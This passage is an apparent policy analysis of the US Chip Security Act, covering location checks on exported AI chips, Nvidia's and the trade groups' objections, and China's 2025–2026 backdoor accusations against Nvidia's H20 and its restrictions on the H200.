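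Congress could do more to meet the objection without giving up location checks. If the clause began "Nothing in this section authorises the Secretary to require", the department could no longer use its power over enhanced mechanisms to require a kill switch. To stop the department from requiring one as a licence condition too, Congress would need a prohibition that applied to the whole Export Control Reform Act. Either change would take away a power that supporters say the bill does not give the department.

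### The defence bill in December 2026

Huizenga filed the amendment with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may vote on, but filing did not make it part of the defence bill (the NDAA). Such measures usually go through a negotiation between the House and Senate over a single text. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the NDAA. Alongside the Chip Security Act, these were the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over sales of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

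The bills gained support in November from a scandal that had little to do with their technical merits. It concerned Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang testified that he never had any indication of this, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said there was growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) said that by early December the president might have "no choice but to bargain". A year earlier the White House had backed Nvidia's successful campaign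 to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill.

Scott's position mattered because the Senate Banking Committee is responsible for export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures.

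An agreement to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill does not settle which version will be included. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the bill's final text, although Bloomberg expected it within days. Faisal describes the measure as directing the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, the department would still choose between the two.

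## The chipmakers' case against a mandate

Nvidia made its public case against built-in controls on 5 August 2025, in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post's title is the slogan about backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Reber had worked in IT and security for the US government for more than ten years, according to his biography on Nvidia's site. The post came a few days after the CAC questioned Nvidia about the H20, and MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes it as an effort to reassure regulators and the public.

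Reber was also addressing Washington, where the Chip Security Act had been introduced three months earlier. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he answers both governments by saying that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Buyers care most about whether the hardware has these features now, but almost all of his arguments are about why policy should not require them, and those would not show a suspicious buyer that today's chips are free of them.

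### Reber's arguments

Reber's main technical objection is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Security engineers prefer defence in depth, a set of several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A kill switch has to let one key or command stop the chip, so anyone who stole that key or command could stop it too. Reber's list of uses for Nvidia's GPUs includes MRI machines, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and supercomputers. An attacker with a common switch could stop many of these machines at once, whereas ordinary faults usually stop them one at a time.

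This is a good argument against a switch that one party can throw for every chip, but the switch may not be the first such weak point. Nvidia's GPUs already accept any firmware signed with Nvidia's key, so a thief who stole the key could write firmware that ruined them. The thief would still have to get it installed, though, and an owner can refuse an update. Refusing would not protect the owner of a chip with a renewable licence, because the chip stops when no renewal arrives. Reber's list of machines also makes the danger look wider than it would be under the present bill. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment covers products for data centres, which leaves out the game consoles and casino machines on the list.

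He then says the law "wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities — not create them", but he names no statute. His example is Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of processor flaws that researchers made public in 2018, which could let one program read another's data. Governments and companies worked together to remove them, and Reber writes that until recently nobody questioned the policy behind that response. But governments have wanted exceptions for decades. Reber himself goes on to discuss the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip with a way in for the US government, and since 1994 a federal law has required American telephone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

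The principle could still be right, but applying it here assumes that the required feature is a vulnerability. Unlike Spectre, which had no purpose and which nobody wanted, a signed reply to a timed challenge has a purpose, and whether it also gives an attacker a way in depends on how engineers build it. The principle is therefore decisive for people who already believe that the check weakens the chip, but it gives no one else a reason to believe so.

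Supporters of remote controls sometimes compare them to the functions that let people find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replies that those are optional software features under the user's control, whereas a hardwired kill switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". This reply combines the difference between software and hardware with the difference between what the owner chooses and what somebody else imposes. But a maker could make software compulsory, such as firmware that only the maker can sign, and some hardware features are optional, such as Caliptra's fuses for the owner's key. Permanence matters because nobody can patch a mistake in silicon after the chip has shipped, but who decides seems more important to the dispute over the bill.

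Reber compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which he means to sound absurd. Some American car lenders do install devices that stop a car from starting if the borrower misses payments, mostly for people with poor credit, who have few other offers. This practice probably helps Reber's case more than it hurts it, because it suggests that people accept such a device when they have no good alternative.

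That leads to his last argument, that controls of this kind would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and so harm the country's economy and security. This is a prediction about buyers, and he offers no figures to support it. It does not depend on his other arguments, because a foreign hospital or bank might refuse to buy a chip that officials in Washington could turn off, even if the kill switch were perfectly secure against hackers.

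### Location checks, which Reber does not mention

Reber argues against kill switches, secret backdoors, and controls that disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". He never mentions location verification. This seems unlikely to be an oversight, because location verification was the main requirement of the Chip Security Act when Cotton introduced it, and the CAC had just raised location tracking together with remote shutdown.

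Reber's arguments apply unevenly to a location check. A thief who stole a chip's signing key could lie about where the chip was, which would help a smuggler, but could not use the check to switch off a hospital's scanner. A check that Congress debated and enacted would hardly be secret, even if the owner disliked it. The phone comparison favours a voluntary check, since finding a phone also relies on its location and Reber doesn't object to the feature when the user controls it. Only the argument about trust remains about as strong, because a buyer might object to being watched as well as to being switched off.

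So the post left Nvidia free to build its own location tool, which it did within months. NBC News later reported that in December 2025 the company announced technology that could meet some of the Chip Security Act's requirements. People who cite the post against the bill also have to assume that a disclosed location check is itself a backdoor or will lead to one, which Reber may well believe but does not argue.

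### The trade associations' letter of July 2025

On 21 July 2025, two weeks before Reber's post, seven trade associations wrote to the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about location checks, asking them to consider alternatives before voting on the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) signed, along with groups representing internet companies, mobile networks, consumer electronics firms and cybersecurity companies. Their objections were mostly practical, and they raised hardly any of Reber's points of principle.

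Their central complaint was that nobody had tested the technology under the conditions it would face. They said engineers had not shown that it was reliable, worked across a worldwide deployment, or held up against people trying to defeat it, and that a demonstration in a controlled setting could not prove any of this. That was a fair description in July 2025. The timing figures in the IAPS report came from ordinary network measurements, and the prototype on the H100 is still rudimentary.

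The associations also pointed out that many data centres have an intermittent internet connection or none. Operators keep such sites offline for security, a measure known as an air gap. A rule that forced operators to connect their machines for a check would remove this protection, so the objection is about security as much as convenience.

The associations also worried about scale, citing tens of millions of chips and servers around the world, including those that buyers already had. They expected smugglers to find ways around the checks, and noted that Chinese developers could get computing power without moving chips, by renting it remotely or travelling abroad. One press report they cited described engineers flying out of China with suitcases full of hard drives. A measure against smuggling can still be worth having even if it does not address these other methods. The US has since written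 separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

Under the letter's alternative, Congress would first give the enforcement agencies more money and staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets many technical standards, would then lead a feasibility review with industry and academics. Congress would write a technology into law only as a last resort, and only after thorough testing in real conditions.

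The Center for AI Safety calls the demand for more study a delay tactic, and quotes Nvidia's own description of software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". That does not fully answer the objection, because a company may be able to build a tool without knowing how well it will work against a determined smuggler on a poor network. But the associations' proposal was also flawed, because chipmakers and their customers were best placed to run a large test. If Congress had to wait for the result, companies that opposed the law could delay it by not running the test.

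Some of the letter also addressed provisions that were still changing. The associations were responding to the bill as Cotton's allies had introduced it in the House, which did not offer audits or company certifications as alternatives to pings. The U.S. House of Representatives draft had already listed both six days before the letter's date.

### The statements of March 2026

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) repeated its opposition on its own in early March 2026, about three weeks before the committee vote. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), SIA president John Neuffer says its members oppose diversion but "cannot support blanket mandates" for untested on-chip mechanisms. That wording does not rule out an audit, or a location check that a company adopts for some of its customers. Neuffer also warns that a rushed law would hamper exports of "the American AI technology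 stack". The Trump administration uses that phrase for selling chips, models and software abroad together, so he was telling Republicans that the bill would interfere with their own president's policy.

Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), stated the argument about trust more carefully. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI grants that companies may have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are. It objects to a government mandate, which it says would create "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" and push likely customers towards other suppliers. On this view, a signed location ping that is acceptable when a cloud company asks for it could still do damage if Congress required it, and better engineering would not remove the objection.

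### What the June 2026 amendment answers

The companies object on grounds of principle, feasibility, cost and trust. Congress changed the bill substantially after the associations wrote their letter, and the changes address some of these objections much better than others.

| Objection | What the companies argue | What the June 2026 amendment answers | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Nobody should build in a control that the owner cannot refuse | It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch | It does not forbid one, and the Secretary could make pings compulsory |
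| Feasibility | Location checks are untested, and some data centres are offline | Audits can take the place of pings, and an assessment comes before the rules | The assessment is short, and resistance to evasion is unproved |
| Cost | New features and reports would burden exporters | The Secretary can choose lighter mechanisms for some companies | More companies may have to supply records |
| Trust | Buyers would see the chips as under US control | A waiver is available if the rules harm competitiveness | The appearance of control remains, and a waiver may come too late |

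The companies have won most on feasibility. The law allows audits as an option, and an inspector can visit a data centre that has no internet connection, so the air-gap objection no longer applies to the law. In the committee's version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the duty also applies only to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. On a natural reading, it would not cover a GPU that is already installed in Frankfurt and stays there.

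The associations also got a kind of study, though a hurried one. The Secretary has 210 days to consult and report, and could give much of the work to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Proper standards take far longer. NIST asked for encryption methods that could withstand quantum computers in 2016 and published its first finished standards for them in 2024. Location checks are a simpler problem and shouldn't take eight years, but 210 days is little time to run a trial in several countries and have experts try to defeat the checks. The amendment allows a Secretary who takes the industry's doubts seriously to start with audits and add pings after a longer trial.

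Cost is harder to judge because the associations gave no figures. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for the landmark network, $12.5 million a year, is about the price of 25 to 40 top eight-GPU servers, which is trivial for an industry of this size. But their estimate leaves out much of what worries an exporter, such as keeping records, tracing chips after they change hands and investigating false alarms. The wider duty to supply records in Huizenga's amendment could add to this work, which would burden a small reseller more than Nvidia.

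The amendment does least to address concerns about trust, and it may even concentrate them among foreign buyers. Because trusted American companies can get by with periodic statements, the buyers most likely to face pings are foreign companies that the department knows less well. These are the customers whose goodwill the associations say they fear losing. The targeting is sensible for enforcement, but to a company in Jakarta it might look as if the US government trusts American firms and monitors all others.

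### AMD, Intel and the companies that support the bill

Nvidia is the most prominent opponent, but the SIA speaks for nearly the whole industry. Its vice-president for government affairs told the Senate Finance Committee that it represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip firms (Isaacs, 2025). NBC News lists AMD, Nvidia's closest American rival in GPUs, as a member, and the 99% share means Intel is almost certainly one too. The SIA's opposition is therefore formally the position of AMD and Intel as well.

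An association's statement is a poor guide to what each member thinks, though. While the SIA was calling the mandates "potentially infeasible", Nvidia's representatives were discussing the technical details with Representative Foster. According to Newsroom America, Foster remembers their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, so it rests on Foster's memory, and he wants the bill to pass. We can't tell from Neuffer's statement whether AMD's and Intel's engineers would have given Foster the same answer.

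In June 2026 a group of other technology companies signed a public letter supporting the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, NBC's report on the letter, describes them as vehemently contesting the claim that the law would hurt American sales abroad. One signatory, GeoComply, said better location verification would be a straightforward win for American security. GeoComply sells location-checking software, so a legal requirement to check locations might be good for its business.

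### The money at stake

Nvidia earns more when it can sell to more countries with fewer conditions, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied for that in person. In December 2025 he met President Trump and Republican senators separately on the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that technology executives were then seeking favourable policies, including limited chip sales to China. In a later statement on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Elizabeth Warren asked whether Huang had been lobbying senators to kill bipartisan bills on chip exports. She had already criticised him for lobbying against the Gain AI Act. Isaacs described semiconductors as one of America's top export industries.

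The chipmakers' financial interest does not make their arguments wrong. Whether a common kill switch creates a single point of failure is an engineering question, and the answer does not depend on who raises it. The interest matters more where outsiders have to take a company's word. Nvidia knows more about its own firmware than legislators do, but it also has a reason to exaggerate how hard the firmware is to change. It likewise knows more about its sales than they do and has a reason to overstate how much it would lose.

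The industry's record on the facts gives some reason for caution. The associations reasonably asked Congress to establish the size of the smuggling problem before legislating. But Huang, who now admits the smuggling, had said for years that he was certain there was none, as CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* recounts. A company's statements are more believable when they don't serve its interest, so the private remarks to Foster, if he reports them accurately, count for more than the SIA's public doubts about feasibility. ITI's concession that location checks can be commercially useful deserves some weight for the same reason.

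Nvidia's commercial interest can also coincide with the public interest. If foreign buyers did turn to other suppliers, Nvidia would lose revenue and the US government would lose some of its influence over who gets advanced chips. That would be true even though Nvidia has an obvious motive for pointing it out.

### Nvidia's position since November 2026

Nvidia's stance began to shift before its recent leadership changes. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned and that Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was taking over temporarily. Nvidia's statement of 30 November quotes Huang as president and chief executive, and Javaid and Bond (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Huang tells Congress he didn't compromise national security*, call him "newly reinstated" the next day.

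That statement of 30 November, which newspapers carried on 1 December, contained the Fleet Intelligence requirement. The requirement covers foreign "neoclouds", cloud providers whose main business is renting out GPUs, and the tool's records are for BIS audits. Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025 as an option for customers. More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs now use it, which is at most about 1% of the tens of millions of chips and servers that the trade associations had in mind, but far more than a laboratory demonstration. The objection that nobody has tried this kind of software in the field is therefore much weaker, although the figure does not show how well the tool works when an owner tries to fool it.

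Nvidia also said it trusted Congress to decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Bloomberg sees the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The timing is reason for some scepticism, since Huang was due to face House investigators the next day.

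The shift has limits. Nvidia supports legislation to give the new rules on remote access a firm legal basis, but on smuggling it says only that it looks forward to working with Congress and the administration. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) goes a little further. He says he has come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", so industry and government must work in partnership. Reber's post, by contrast, presents government mainly as a threat to secure hardware. But Huang does not mention the Chip Security Act in his evidence, nor does he withdraw Reber's objection to kill switches.

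## China's regulators and the H20

The Trump administration stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20 to China in April 2025, after the chip had been on sale there for well over a year. According to Asia Times, China agreed at trade talks in London that June to resume exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In return, the United States agreed to let shipments of H20s, chip-design software and aircraft engine parts resume. Jensen Huang announced the reversal in Beijing in mid-July. Within about a week, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips.

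The reversal got a mixed reception in China. Two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip, not an advanced one, and said that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Beijing had asked for the H20, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). This denial appears to conflict with Asia Times' account of the London bargain.

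In July, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors, which a manufacturer could use to turn on a microphone or to collect data and send it back. The ministry suggested domestic chips and operating systems for people in confidential posts. The same month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told several agencies to explore using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The word "existing" implied that some of these features were already available, which would have interested Chinese officials.

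### The summons of 31 July

On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

Such a summons is a formal interview and usually carries no penalty. Geopolitechs cites Articles 56, 44 and 64 of the three laws, each of which lets a regulator call in a company after discovering a significant security risk. The largest fine it mentions for a company is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a negligible amount for Nvidia.

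The serious threat was a formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC had used against Micron, an American maker of memory chips. It opened that review on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure, which are mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, had to stop dealing with Micron, and private firms became wary of it too. Nvidia knew that a review could have such effects, although the CAC did not open one of the H20 when it issued the summons.

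### What the American experts had "revealed"

The CAC gave two reasons: that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that the technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were mature. The first was accurate, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May.

The second claim is vaguer, and English versions of it differ. *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a Xinhua report carried by China Daily, says the technologies "of Nvidia chips have matured". In the Associated Press report *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, Tang (2025) took the CAC to mean that Nvidia had developed mature technology for the purpose. The version relayed by Schneier goes furthest, saying the chips already "have location tracking" and can shut down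 remotely. Engineers may call a technology mature because they know how to build it, even if no chip on sale contains it. English-speaking readers mostly saw the stronger claim that the chips already contain the technology.

The CAC did not name its experts. The German technology site heise online, in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), knew of no confirmation that the technology existed and called the experts' identity questionable. The closest published match, and apparently the report that Chinese state media had in mind, is CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024). The report said that much of the hardware its proposal needed was already on sale, including in Nvidia's chips, but it was referring to existing security features. The operating licence was only a proposal, and the report said that it should not depend on secret monitoring or backdoors. The report therefore gives good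 support to the view that engineers could turn this hardware into a remote control with more work, but none to the view that Nvidia had done so.

Representative Foster may have added to the impression when the House bill appeared by saying, as a physicist and former chip designer, that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. That month Huang said nearly the opposite, that a server weighing tons was easy enough to keep track of but the chips were impossible to find once Nvidia had sold them. Chinese officials could reasonably discount this, because Huang had an interest in discouraging the bill.

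The two grounds are also hard to reconcile. If Nvidia's chips could already report their location, Congress would have had little reason to order the company to add the function. An intelligence agency might have a secret capability that Congress doesn't know about, or that prosecutors can't use in court, but the bill wouldn't be evidence of it.

### Nvidia's denial and the demand for proof

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". This denial did not mention tracking, which the CAC had raised first. Reber's post followed five days later.

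There is still no good public account of what Nvidia then told the regulator. *NVIDIAs H20 Chips and China* (2025), from the Indian defence think tank CLAWS, described what passed between the two as "not well known". As far as public reporting shows, no one in the sixteen months since has published technical evidence of a hidden tracker or off-switch in the H20, such as a piece of firmware, a captured message, or a test in which a chip stopped on command. The outside researchers who intercepted an H100's traffic were studying how attestation works, not looking for hidden functions, so their study doesn't clear the H20 either.

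*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued that the burden of proof lay with Nvidia in a commentary titled "How Can We Trust You, Nvidia?" (The Daily Signal's translation). According to GIXtools, the commentary said that only "convincing security evidence" would restore the market's trust, and described what might happen if somebody exploited a weakness in the chips. A few days later, Reber's post used the same kind of example to argue against kill switches.

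Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, made a more technical attack on the H20 on the weekend of 9 August. Such accounts are not the government, but Tom's Hardware notes that Beijing often uses them to shape opinion. Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China* reports the account's claims that the hardware might contain thresholds that shut the chip down under certain physical conditions, or an altered bootloader (the firmware that starts the rest). The account also claimed that an update to CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform that developers depend on, could introduce a secret vulnerability. Tech Edition (2025) adds that the account's article cited an American surveillance initiative of 1992 as a precedent.

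These claims describe how somebody could build a backdoor. Processors shut down when they overheat to prevent damage, and the temperature threshold becomes a kill switch only if an outsider can change it. The argument about updates is stronger because a chip's owner cannot read most of Nvidia's firmware, so the company could in principle sign and send out a version with extra functions.

The rest of the article was about the H20's performance rather than backdoors. It said the chip could not train models with a trillion parameters and managed only 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, against 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced GPUs. The ratio is low largely because the H20 was deliberately slowed. The article concluded that as consumers "we certainly have the option not to buy it", according to the translation in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

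### Why a clean chip is so hard to prove

*People's Daily* had asked Nvidia to prove that its chip had no backdoor, which Nvidia could not easily do. Somebody would have to account for everything in the chip and its software, whereas one repeatable demonstration is enough to show that a backdoor exists.

Testing cannot prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Suppose a designer hid a function that activates only when the chip receives one particular 128-bit number. The chip would work normally until a tester happened to send that number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so a laboratory trying a billion every second would need around 10²² years to try them all.

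Attestation cannot reassure a buyer who fears Nvidia, or fears that Washington has pressured Nvidia, because a hidden function in the official firmware would still have a correct hash and a valid signature.

Nvidia could let inspectors read its source code, but they would then have to build the firmware themselves and confirm that it matched what the chip runs, bit for bit. To check the circuits, they would also need the design files and a way to confirm that the factory had built what the files describe. Chips in the H20's family have about 80 billion transistors. A laboratory can take a chip apart and photograph it layer by layer, but this destroys the chip and leaves the others unexamined. A Chinese commentator cited by Asia Times, drawing on remarks by Zhou Hongyi of the security company Qihoo 360, argues that somebody could implant malicious code during manufacture, packaging or testing,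 and that the final buyer would struggle to notice.

Even after a complete inspection, inspectors who found a bug that let an outsider take control could not tell whether an engineer had left it there by mistake or on purpose. The next update could also undo whatever assurance they had gained.

Western governments have faced the same problem as buyers. In 2019 the United States acted against Huawei's network equipment because of fears about backdoors. In Britain, specialists at a dedicated centre had examined Huawei's source code for years, but the centre's oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the specialists could not reliably match the code they read to the software on the equipment. Nvidia would probably face the same difficulty in Beijing, even if it opened its code to the CAC.

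A buyer who can't get proof has to go by likelihood. The rule for revising a belief is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a backdoor ÷ chance of it if there is none)

A company without a backdoor would deny having one, and so would nearly any company that had one. The likelihood ratio for Nvidia's denial is therefore close to 1, and the denial barely changes the odds that a backdoor exists. This is not a criticism of Nvidia, because an honest company can't say anything that a dishonest one couldn't also say.

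The American proposals can have more effect, mainly on what buyers expect in future. Owners keep installing firmware for years after buying a chip, and a law or a secret order could change what that firmware does. Supporters of the Chip Security Act add to this worry when they try to reassure chipmakers. The Center for AI Safety stresses that location checks need only a software update. To an owner in Shanghai, this means that the checks could be added to chips already installed.

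Even a small chance of a remote shutdown can affect which chips a customer buys. In a hypothetical example, a bank would lose 10 billion yuan if its AI systems stopped, and it puts the chance of a remote shutdown over the chips' lifetime at 1%, so its expected loss is 100 million yuan. If a bill in Washington leads the bank to raise its estimate to 3%, the expected loss rises to 300 million yuan. Domestic chips that cost 200 million yuan more in total are then the better buy, even though the Nvidia chips themselves have not changed.

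### The trackers in the shipments

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had been secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips to find out whether they went on to China. The report gave suspicious buyers more solid evidence, and Schneider and Zhang wrote, "China's security apparatus was onto something!" Anonymous sources told Reuters that law enforcement hoped to use the tracking data to build cases against people who profit from breaking the export rules.

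Schneider and Zhang describe the trackers as going into chips, but Reuters reported that they were in the packaging of shipments and sometimes inside the servers. Each tracker is a separate device with its own power supply and radio. A buyer can find it by opening the packaging or server, and it doesn't change the GPU's circuits or firmware. The officials were also looking for smugglers, so a Chinese company that bought H20s legally was not the obvious target.

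The report shows that American agencies will hide tracking equipment in American products without telling the buyer, which is stronger evidence of intent than any think-tank paper. It makes it rather more likely that the US government would use a location backdoor in the H20 if one existed. But it also makes it somewhat less likely that the H20 had a working one in 2025, because officials who could already locate every Nvidia GPU through its own hardware would have little need to hide devices in boxes. A cautious buyer would probably give more weight to the government's willingness to use a backdoor, since that will still matter for the next chip.

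### Guidance against buying

Pressure on China's big technology companies grew after the summons, although some well-informed observers had expected it to pass without serious consequences. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, expected the companies to keep buying the H20 and pointed out that a summons to Walmart earlier that year seemed to have ended without further action.

On 12 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to some companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for work related to the government or national security. The operator of a Chinese data centre told the Financial Times that buying H20s when domestic alternatives existed had become "politically incorrect", according to Schneider and Zhang. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* reports that AMD, which had also won American permission to resume sales, met similar reluctance.

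On 17 September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had also made for the Chinese market. The CAC's public complaint in July had concerned only the H20.

The authorities gave this guidance in private and published no ban, so its exact terms are known only through journalists' sources. Officials can tighten informal guidance, relax it or make exceptions without announcing a change of policy, and they don't have to show any evidence about the chip.

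### The H200 and the position in late 2026

The US eased its restrictions on AI chip sales to China just as Beijing was tightening its own. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the US began reviewing export applications for the chip case by case, subject to security conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the H200's processing performance at more than six times the H20's. American officials approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

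Beijing let H200 chips in slowly. The first deliveries arrived in August 2026 under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people quoted by Reuters in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Several of the biggest internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of the reported allowance.

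Chinese companies bear much of the burden. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026), a Russian summary of the same Reuters report, adds that Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers cannot fully meet the demand for AI chips. The companies waiting for H200s had already decided they wanted them, despite what *People's Daily* had written about trusting Nvidia.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, spoke only generally of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The United States may soon block sales too.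 Senator Scott told the Banking Committee on 3 December that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. As of early December 2026, legal sales have stopped, and neither government seems in a hurry to restart them.

### Security, industry or bargaining

Observers have offered three main explanations for Beijing's behaviour. The simplest is that the officials meant what they said. People close to the CAC told Chen that the regulator was concerned about future risks, after warnings that the United States might one day disable Nvidia's chips remotely. This concern would apply even without a backdoor in the H20, because a foreign supplier controls the firmware and a foreign government might pressure that supplier. Later events have done little to ease it. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies,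 and Huang has told the Senate that his company is "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government about smuggling.

Beijing's actions have not consistently fit this explanation. The H20 had been on the market since late 2023, but regulators did not summon Nvidia over it until July 2025, though the chip had not changed. The H200 comes from the same generation, so any hidden switch in the H20 could well be in the H200 too. Yet Chinese officials have let ByteDance and Tencent install some H200s and have made no comparable public accusation against that chip. A real security policy might keep such chips out of ministries and power stations but allow them for a video app, and the August 2025 notices did reportedly stress government work. But that policy would not explain why hundreds of thousands of chips meant for private internet companies are held up in Hong Kong.

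Support for domestic chipmakers explains the warehouse much better. Reuters' sources attribute the import limits to Beijing's reluctance to depend further on American technology. The Ministry of State Security's July warning ended by advising the use of domestic chips, and Yuyuan Tantian complained about the H20's speed and energy use, which are reasons to prefer a rival product. Lutnick and Bessent gave Beijing another reason to limit imports by saying publicly that the H20 might hold Huawei back. Schneider and Zhang suggest that the ministries in charge of industry wanted to steer demand towards Huawei while keeping access to Nvidia's chips until Huawei could supply enough of its own. A total ban would have hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times.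 Case-by-case licences let officials protect Huawei's market while relieving the worst shortages.

The third explanation is bargaining, and the best evidence for it is the timing. American and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm on 28 and 29 July 2025, and the CAC summoned Nvidia two days later. Capital Brief's report on the state-media criticism mentions a Financial Times story from the same days that China wanted the US to ease other export controls. Schneider and Zhang think Chinese diplomats could use the warnings to argue that China did not much want the H20, so the American decision to sell it was no concession and Beijing owed nothing in return. Beijing could then hold out for something it valued more, such as high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment. They also consider whether a show of reluctance might calm opponents of the sales in Congress.

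Bargaining explains the timing of the summons but not what followed. Trump later offered a much better chip, and Beijing restricted that one too. If the accusations had been mainly a way to get better terms, one would expect the pressure to ease once Trump offered them. Chen reads the summons partly as a show of strength for a domestic audience after the AI Action Plan, but that too would explain the events of one summer better than a policy that has lasted more than a year.

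The motives can coexist, and Schneider and Zhang argue that each ministry had its own. Industrial policy looks like the main reason for the 2026 limits, with the security worry real but secondary. If so, dropping the Chip Security Act would probably not reopen the Chinese market, because Beijing would still want its companies to buy from Huawei. The American proposals gave Chinese officials a public reason for the policy that was hard to refute and that buyers in other countries could also take seriously.

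## Would a mandated check make chips less secure?

The CAC never explained how a location check would weaken a chip. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, tried to in mid-2025, when he argued that the Chip Security Act could "inadvertently" make American chips less secure. American government and military users buy the same chips as foreign customers, so an adversary who found a flaw in the mechanism might learn where the most sensitive American machines are. The same flaw could let an attacker disrupt or disable the chips. O'Grady adds that old chips could keep flaws that newer designs had removed, and that security teams already struggle with products their makers no longer support.

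He was writing about the bill as introduced, which included a study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. He wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. The drafters have since removed that study, but his other points still apply.

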